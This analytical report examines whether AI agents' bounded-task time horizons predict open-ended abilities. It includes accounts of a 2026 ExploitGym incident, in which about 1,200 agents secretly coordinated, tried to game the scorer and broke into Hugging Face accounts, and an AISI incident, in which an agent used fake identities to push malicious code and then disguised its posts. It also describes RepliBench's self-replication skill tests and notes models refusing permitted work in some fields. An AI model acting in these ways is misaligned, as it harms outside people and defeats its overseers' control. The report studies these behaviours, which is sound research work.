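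Choosing a research direction offers no such check. An experiment may take days and a lot of computing power, and a disappointing result could mean that the idea was bad or that the agent tested it badly. TechRadar reports that, according to OpenAI, agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

Anthropic has tried to supply a substitute with a later harness, described by InfoQ (2026), in which separate agents plan, build and evaluate. It helped with work whose quality is partly a matter of taste. Teams still have to write the criteria and calibrate the evaluating agent against human judgement before they can rely on its scores, much as Bun's programmers had set the standard in advance with their tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro had neither criteria nor a calibrated evaluator when it kept rewriting a poem in the Village, and it had no way to tell which version to keep.

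## Tests and incidents in which agents took resources or goals nobody gave them

Agents told to make money mostly failed when they had to find their own customers. But in the summer of 2026, agents working on bounded tests set themselves goals nobody had requested, recruited other agents to help, and used computers and accounts outside the scope of their tasks. These incidents are the main evidence that agents have more open-ended ability than their business results suggest. Earlier evidence came from tests that directly required the relevant skills.

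### Testing the skills one at a time

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a benchmark called RepliBench that separately tests the skills an agent would need to copy itself across the internet and keep running. The agent would have to get money and computing power, obtain a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), start that copy on a new computer, and keep it there. For example, a test may require the agent to buy computing power from a cloud provider or pass the identity checks that financial companies require. AISI simulates these services where possible.

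AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto a new computer and keep their access to it. AISI judged them unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing.

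Agents did well on simulated tests of obtaining money, while those selling to real customers sold almost nothing. This difference is less surprising than it looks, because a simulated payment company accepts an agent that follows the right steps, but a real customer can ignore a good email.

AISI uses the list of skills mainly to identify models that probably can't replicate on their own because they can't do all the component tasks. It does not claim that a model that passes them all could replicate on its own. One reason is that failures compound across stages, so an agent with an independent 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. Retrying would help less than it does in software, because a bank that spots a false identity may not allow a second attempt. Staying in operation also requires ongoing work.

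Tests built from a list of skills could also miss an agent that succeeds some other way, perhaps with help from other agents, because the test-makers decide which skills an agent would need and test one agent at a time.

Finally, the tests measure ability, which is what an agent can do when told to, rather than *inclination*, which is what it tends to do without being told. An agent can have either without the other. AISI reported no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. An agent that is inclined to take resources but bad at it may leave little trace.

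### How 1,200 isolated agents found one another

In July 2026, OpenAI tested some of its models on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task asks an agent to attack a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some could run for days.

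METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did until 13 July. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with access to about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report, but METR states that the report discloses any removal important to its conclusions.

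On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same internal service for installing software, and found a way to leave a message there asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the service as a message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task and could have submitted it for full marks. However, they had read the benchmark's research paper and believed that the scorer would check how each agent got its flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, yet the agents spent days looking for ways around it, which is a serious failure of completion judgement. The message board probably made this worse, since new agents learned about the supposed check from agents that already believed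 in it.

### Dividing up the work

About ten hours after the first message, another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the newcomer took over the research and began assigning work. METR estimates that the newcomer issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from nearly a fifth on its first day to about a twentieth as other coordinators became busier. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the newcomer.

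The agents pursued three main ideas: replacing the program they had to attack with an easier one, altering the record of their own actions, and interfering with the grading. Nobody had suggested any of these aims, and each one required agents to choose further subgoals. The agents also developed rules for working together, under which an agent could claim a job, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, another agent looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

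The agents often cooperated clumsily. One gave other agents only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal. Another confidently made a wrong prediction about when the agents' computers would next restart. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, but had trouble telling how much of the coordination helped and how much was distraction.

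Some agents also risked failing their tasks to run experiments for the group. A run ends when the agent submits its answer, so no agent could watch its own answer being scored. Agents near the end of their budgets therefore arranged for the others to get information about the scorer after the submitting agent had stopped. Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early, so they had little to lose. One agent still had a very large budget and hesitated, but agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero".

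### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

On 10 July, agents began using other people's accounts at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the following days, they gained access to parts of its internal systems. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

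| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other attempts. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the agents more simply as trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR's account fits the agents' beliefs better, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. But the two motives overlap, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

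In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found that agents often said their actions were outside their task, and that none concluded OpenAI had intended them. One agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed away. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The transcripts do not support Fortune's (2026) report in July that the models did not know they were hacking. They do support the statement of a Hugging Face employee, quoted by Fortune, that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

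A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. By then the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer.

For these findings, METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. The model made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated they were, so the message counts are more reliable than the descriptions of teamwork.

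### Where the habits came from

The other 95% or so ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had learned some of this behaviour earlier. On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note in shared storage asking for it. Other agents found similar notes and began to use them as a message board.

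OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes they also learned to cooperate in settings without the tool. Training sometimes rewarded the results of this cooperation. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to exchange, rose sharply.

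OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when their tasks were harder and when they could reason for longer. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and harness that ChatGPT uses. The model's abilities presumably stayed much the same, so the difference is mostly in how inclined it was to compromise infrastructure. The figure comes from one benchmark, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments.

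### Fake colleagues at AISI

AISI had its own incident two weeks later. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs.

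In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get a public software project to accept malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it had not specifically forbidden deception either.

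An agent also left public messages that offered to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it had created. Later agents found and used these, so the effort continued beyond a single run without any one agent having to persist. The 10 runs were therefore not independent, and 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would start doing this on its own.

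AISI concludes that the agent acted to complete its task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents behaved this way even in some runs where they had what they needed, so impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real, and the transcripts contain evidence both that it did and that it didn't. An agent that thinks it is in a simulation may treat a real maintainer as part of the test.

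### General autonomy or an overgrown bounded task

These incidents could be early signs of general autonomy. Agents turned a hopeless assignment into achievable goals, obtained accounts, computers and help, and kept projects going after individual agents had stopped. Some gave up part of their own chances of success to help the group, which a simple drive for a higher score doesn't readily explain.

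These actions could also have come from agents pursuing a bounded score beyond the limits of the task. All the agents' projects led back to the scorer, and almost all the discussion concerned unsolved tasks. The reasons METR lists for agents joining the attack do not include earning money or staying in operation after the task. The apparent altruism may be a habit from cooperative training, applied where it didn't belong.

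The second reading better explains what the agents wanted, but it doesn't make them any less capable. The July agents formed subgoals and acquired resources more successfully than any agent that tried to run a business. ExploitGym's score would have recorded none of this, only a failure, or a false success if the agents had submitted their flags.

The agents' success may not carry over well to other work. They worked with software, where they could test an idea in minutes and share a method that other agents could repeat exactly. They also took what they needed without asking, whereas a shopkeeper usually has to persuade people. Their goal came from outside, so the incidents provide little evidence about whether agents can decide what is worth pursuing.

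Researchers could distinguish between the two readings by letting agents keep running after they earn full marks. In ExploitGym, submitting an answer ended the run, so nobody saw what an agent would do with its accounts, allies and remaining budget once the score no longer mattered.

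## Do longer time horizons predict these abilities?

ExploitGym's score missed skills that agents showed in the Hugging Face break-in. In the business trials, by contrast, models that can finish long software tasks couldn't sell a rewritten résumé. Both results bear on a claim people often draw from METR's chart, that models with longer time horizons are also better at open-ended work. If so, the rising curve is a forecast of agents that will run shops, raise money and manage their own projects.

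The claim that longer time horizons predict open-ended skill has a loose and a strict version. In the loose version, both improve over the years, so horizons are a rough guide to when open-ended skill will arrive. In the strict version, of two models released in the same month, the one with the longer horizon will run a business better. Forecasters mostly need the loose version, but a business owner choosing a model today needs the strict one.

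### Messy tasks inside METR's suite

Kwa and colleagues tested a loose version of this question on their own task suite. They scored their longer tasks by how many of 16 "messiness" factors each one had. These factors separate hard real work from tests, and include whether a task limits the agent's resources, is novel, or has surroundings that change while the agent works. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. But the trends for messier and tidier tasks rose similarly, and progress on the messier ones showed no sign of levelling off.

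A constant handicap of this kind only delays a forecast. Suppose the horizon on messy work is always 1/c of the horizon on tidy work, and both double every D months. Messy work then lags by

lag = D · log₂ c

If agents' time horizon on messy tasks is a quarter of their horizon on tidy ones, and both double every four months, agents reach any given task length on messy tasks eight months later than on tidy ones. A forecast based on tidy tasks goes badly wrong only if horizons on messy tasks also grow more slowly. If tidy horizons doubled every four months and messy ones every eight, the ratio between them would grow 2.8-fold each year.

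The parallel trends are weaker evidence of open-ended ability than they look. The comparison can only show the effect of factors that vary between tasks, and in this suite a program scores every task and no task involves another autonomous agent. Even the messier tasks are therefore closed. The models also date from early 2025 or before. When the researchers read transcripts of failed runs, they noticed that agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out relevant information, conditions a shopkeeper faces for much of the day.

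In a smaller experiment, METR tested three models on five real issues from one of its own code projects, and the project's maintainers graded each solution by hand. In one issue, a program crashed because it couldn't find a chart file. A maintainer fixed it in five minutes and an outside contractor in 81. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 on it, and the older GPT-4o averaged 0.35. Another issue asked for a change to a statistical procedure. A maintainer needed 20 minutes, a contractor spent 113 minutes on an attempt that earned 0.25, and all three models scored zero on every run. Across the five issues, the models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would.

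A time horizon therefore describes the work of a capable newcomer. Much of a maintainer's advantage comes from knowledge built up over months on the project. Persistence across sessions should give the same kind of knowledge to an agent that has run a shop since spring. Agents never get to build up such knowledge in the suite, so a long horizon doesn't show whether they can.

### Horizons outside software

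In January 2026, METR published a note by one of the horizon paper's main authors correcting common misreadings of it. The same method had given fairly similar horizons for mathematics and software. Horizons for visual computer use, where the agent works from images of a screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

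The lag formula converts a handicap of 40 to 100 times into a lag of 21 to 27 months if horizons double every four months, or three to four years if they double every seven. Both figures assume that the two kinds of horizon grow at the same speed, which nobody has established. The handicap matters for open-ended work because many websites that a business needs are designed for people who can see the page and use a mouse. A model with a 16-hour software horizon would have a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes on such sites if the handicap still held. Some of the failures in the AI Village look more like this problem than like bad judgement.

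Even within software, the note adds, METR's closed tasks differ from most projects that take people months, because those projects require collaboration. For example, a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. The author concludes that there is no right answer as to which it means, because METR has no tasks that involve a back-and-forth with a human.

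One result casts doubt on whether task length measures difficulty at all. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of about 1,400 freelance software jobs with their real prices. A job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. METR's note describes the reason as still unknown.

The note defends the long-run trend, in which time horizons double every six to seven months, and its extrapolation to a one-month horizon by 2030. On bounded tasks, that forecast now looks cautious. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This is a second-hand account of the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, who add in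 their title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Why short tasks remain hard to hand over

Soon after METR's paper came out, Epoch AI objected that the best models had a horizon of about an hour, yet people were still writing their own emails, most of which take far less time.

Part of Epoch's answer is reliability. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% multiplies the odds of success by four and cuts the horizon to about a quarter. If the horizon keeps shrinking in proportion to the odds, requiring 99% success, or odds of 99 to 1, would cut the 50% horizon about a hundredfold, from 16 hours to about ten minutes, for example. The January note says nobody can measure horizons at that level yet. That would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each length bracket, almost all of them free of errors. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above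 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

How much reliability an agent needs depends on whether it can recover from its mistakes. An agent that orders the wrong crisps can order differently next week, but one that sells a $50,000 store credit for $1,000 may go bankrupt. Tasks in METR's suite rarely penalize a single mistake, so neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon distinguishes agents that make small errors from agents that make ruinous ones.

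The other part of Epoch's answer is that real tasks depend on context. The article lists what an AI would have lacked to answer emails its author had received. It wouldn't have known whether he was interested in a possible job or when he was free, or what he and a colleague had already said in conversation about a project. Calendar access is easy to arrange, and many agents now have it. Preferences and unrecorded conversations are harder to supply, and an owner who has to write them all out has already done much of the work.

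### Tests in which the agent has to find the facts

Newer benchmarks try to measure this by putting the context somewhere in the agent's workplace instead of in the instructions. The most ambitious is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026. It covers eleven fields where the firm expects advanced AI to earn the most money, including chip design, biology, finance, law and software engineering.

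Under30CEO, a business site, describes a finance task in which the agent joins a mock private equity deal to buy about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The default limit is eight hours of running time. The agent has to find the facts among roughly 2,000 files, as a junior associate would. By contrast, GDPval, OpenAI's earlier test of office work, puts every necessary detail in the prompt.

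*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 12% of the time. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. Since each field carries equal weight, Opus 5.5 must have averaged nearly 15% in the other nine fields. Less than a month after launch, by 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

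Results were similar on AA-Briefcase, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Agents work through projects that would take weeks, built from thousands of scattered messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources.

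These scores are low partly because of how the test was designed. An agent that meets each of 20 independent criteria 90% of the time will meet all 20 on only 12% of tasks. Kan and colleagues also wanted tasks that current models seldom solve, so that the test could still distinguish between future models. A low score therefore doesn't measure how far agents are behind people. Safety filters lower some scores further, because some models refuse work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

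GDPx is also still a bounded test by the definition used for METR's suite, since someone else chose the goal and decided what counts as done. It adds only the search for context. The stronger models' errors in AA-Briefcase suggest that this addition is enough to expose a weakness, even when the goal is fixed.

### Ranking the same models twice

Testing the strict version of the claim requires comparing models. Among models with a published balance on Vending-Bench 2, which simulates running a vending machine for a year, METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol earned about $1,600 more on the benchmark, but the margins of error on both horizons are so wide that either could be longer.

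Another score on bounded work has to stand in. Six models that were current in the autumn of 2026 have published results on both GDPx and Vending-Bench 2, and a *rank correlation* can measure how well the two rankings agree. Rank the n models on each test and write d for the difference between a model's two ranks. Spearman's coefficient, the usual version, is then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n (n² − 1) )

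It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model | GDPx score | Rank | Vending-Bench 2 balance | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 16.4% | 1 | $9,628 | 4 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | 2 | $9,235 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | 3 | $16,484 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | 4 | $15,515 | 2 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.9% | 5 | $10,537 | 3 | 4 |
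| GLM-5.3 | 2.7% | 6 | $8,164 | 6 | 0 |

The squared rank differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/210, or 0.14. On this evidence, GDPx scores barely predict which models will make money running a vending machine. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored less than a quarter as much as Opus 5.5 on GDPx but earned 88% as much in the simulation.

Six models are too few to settle the matter, though. Randomly shuffling one of the rankings would give a ρ of 0.14 or higher about 40% of the time, and ρ would have to reach 0.83 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The Vending-Bench ranks could also easily change. Grok 4.7, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 finished within $1,302 of one another, and Andon Labs gives margins of $1,604 for the previous Grok and $2,094 for Opus 5. If Grok had finished just below the two Claude models, ρ would be 0.54. Safety filters affect the rankings too. At launch, Astra rose from third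 to first on GDPx when the three fields affected by the filters were left out. If it took first place in the table and the others kept their order, ρ would be 0.37.

Comparing models across generations gives a much stronger correlation, but a misleading one. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored higher than the one before on ARC-AGI-3 in the foundation's own harness. They ranked in the same order on Vending-Bench 2, so ρ is 1. But these models were also released in that order, between February and September 2026, and almost any two things that improve with time will line up this way. The result supports the loose version of the claim but can't support the strict one, because release date would have predicted the Vending-Bench balances equally well.

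Even the loose version needs qualifying, because time horizons and Vending-Bench 2 balances have grown at different rates. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 to 4 months grows eight- to tenfold in a year, while the best balance on Vending-Bench 2 only tripled between November 2025 and November 2026. The comparison is rough, since dollars and hours are different units and a single vending machine can only sell so much, but a forecaster who assumed that profits would keep pace with horizons would still have been badly wrong.

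More data would help. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 models to have a good chance of detecting it. Andon Labs' leaderboard lists 63, but many are old, so an analysis would have to compare models of similar age to keep release dates from determining the result again.

### The same exercise with real money

There are even fewer real businesses to compare. All 15 invented businesses in Andon Labs' trial lost money. The OpenAI and Anthropic businesses reportedly ran on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which rank first and second on GDPx. The best Google model on that leaderboard ranks fifth.

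| Maker | Order on GDPx | Order by smallest average loss | Order by number of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 3 | 2 |

GDPx predicted the three makers' ranking by losses perfectly (ρ = 1) but predicted their ranking by sales badly (ρ = −0.5). Three makers can be ranked in only six orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance one time in six.

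The trouble is partly a floor effect. When every model fails, the differences between them mostly reflect how much each spent before failing, which no measure of ability can predict well. In the second AI Village fundraiser, much stronger models raised about a quarter as much as their predecessors, but nearly everything else had changed too, so the drop is hard to attribute to the models.

### Can one number describe a model?

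People who expect horizons to predict open-ended skill often assume that a model has a single level of ability that shows up everywhere. Statisticians call this a *general factor*. In its simplest form, the score of model m on test b is

score(m, b) = a(b) + λ(b) · g(m) + noise

where g(m) is the model's general ability, a(b) reflects how easy the test is, and λ(b), the test's *loading*, is how strongly general ability affects the result. Forecasts often rest on the idea. Naam notes that some extrapolations of METR's chart rely on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which condenses many benchmark results into one number per model.

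There is some support for this within bounded work. Kwa and colleagues found that different models tended to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73. Squaring that figure gives the share of variation that two models have in common, which is roughly half on average. So the suite has something like a common scale of difficulty, which makes a single horizon per model a sensible summary. But the correlation comes from one collection of mostly software tasks, and it can't show where selling candles to strangers would fall on that scale.

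A general factor can explain most benchmark scores and still poorly predict results on a test outside the collection. If scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on the factor. If the time horizon had a loading of 0.9, as a good summary of bounded skill should, and running a business had a loading of 0.5, the two would correlate at 0.45. The horizon would then account for only about a fifth of the variance in business results. Nobody has measured the loading for running a business with enough models to get a reliable estimate.

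The limited evidence suggests that other factors matter too. Kan and colleagues report that all the leading models are uneven across the eleven fields, and that models from one developer are sometimes strong and weak in the same places. One would expect this if each developer's training has its own effect on top of general ability. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first on GDPx overall but does badly at software engineering, the field METR mostly uses to measure time horizons. Results are also uneven within one model family, as Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 each earned less on Vending-Bench 2 than the model before it.

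### The argument that the rest will follow

Kwa and colleagues give reasons to expect that AIs with longer time horizons will also have these abilities. They chose a one-month horizon as their landmark partly because new employees start to become productive after about a month. An AI that could complete month-long tasks might therefore learn the background of a job as a new employee does, and so handle work that depends on it. They add that AI abilities in different areas have tended to rise together, so a model with a one-month horizon in software may be highly capable in general. They also cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who has argued that an AI could found start-ups if it could outperform, on any task, most knowledgeable people who had a month to do it.

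Ngo's condition is much stronger than a one-month software horizon, as Kwa and colleagues note. Their point about recruits also has a weakness. A recruit's first month is long because the recruit lacks background, while a month-long task in METR's suite supplies the background and is long because it contains a month of work.

Epoch AI replies with a historical comparison, citing Tamay Besiroglu's estimate of what time horizons would have been if researchers had measured them with chess. By that measure, computers of the early 1990s could already work for hours or days, and some researchers at the time saw chess as a path to general intelligence. The estimate relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, as Epoch acknowledges. Language models are also far broader than chess programs, so the comparison shows that a long horizon in one field can fail to predict ability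 in others, but not that this is true of language models.

The better evidence for transfer is that the best models no longer stop selling partway through a simulated year. Improvements since 2025 have helped with persistence as well as with code.

### Training on whatever can be graded

On a more pessimistic view, scores on suites like METR's overstate open-ended skill because the suites sample the kind of work that models have practised most. Developers train their models with reinforcement learning on huge numbers of tasks that software can grade. The January note from METR argues that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so a gradable test that doesn't overstate models' abilities would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks, "which is hard".

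MIT Technology Review made a similar point about the November update, according to Newsroom America. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher picks a new direction. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied the limits of AI benchmarks, told the magazine he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's attempt to test them. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR cautions this figure may exaggerate the real gain, because the index behind it covers tasks that are easy to check.

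If this view is right, the gap between bounded and open-ended work should widen as training intensifies, and Naam argues that it has. He finds that the length of task that agents inside OpenAI handle at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This contradicts the parallel trends that Kwa and colleagues found for messy and tidy tasks.

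The two results measure different things, so neither outweighs the other. Kwa and colleagues compared two groups of test tasks across several years of models, up to early 2025. Naam compared four months of records from one company, OpenAI, with a projection, and the mix of jobs its researchers delegated was changing during that time. Records from several companies, covering the same kinds of job for a year or more, would better test whether the curves are diverging.

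Practice on gradable tasks may build skills that carry over to other work, which would weaken the pessimists' case. METR's November exercises slightly support this, since newer models came closer to the required standard at designing evaluations, a task that isn't graded automatically. But a skill can also depend on specific practice, as running a business would if Petersson is right that Claude Opus 4.8's simulated profits fell because Anthropic had dropped some business training.

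### Profit as a training signal

Petersson's explanation also gives some reason for optimism. Business skill may lag only because developers have spent less effort on it than on code, and it could catch up quickly once they try. A bank balance is very easy to grade, so by the January note's logic a developer could train on it. The jump on GDPx from 12% to 19.3% within a month suggests that new models can improve quickly on an unfamiliar test. According to Tamindir, the 14 start-ups that supplied the test's tasks sell training data to AI developers, so practice material for searching through thousands of files is presumably already for sale.

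Developers can afford to train models on simulated profit. A year of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Astra costs about $810 in model fees at public prices, so 10,000 practice runs would cost about $8 million. Ten thousand real shops, each with Andon Market's starting budget of $100,000, would cost $1 billion, and each would take a year to produce a result. A developer would therefore train mostly in simulation, where customers follow a formula and suppliers never remember being lied to. The model might learn to beat the simulation without learning to run a shop. Claude Fable 5.2 partly did this when it recalled the formula from the published paper.

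Online businesses give faster feedback, since a seller can see clicks, replies and payments within hours. But rewarding money alone is dangerous. In training, a single payment on one of Qwen's unearned invoices would have taught the model to send more. Agents already break rules when a score is at stake. Tamindir reports that in GDPx's alignment tests, models violated at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity attempts. A developer who trained on real profit would need people to check how the agents earned it, so the grading would no longer be automatic.
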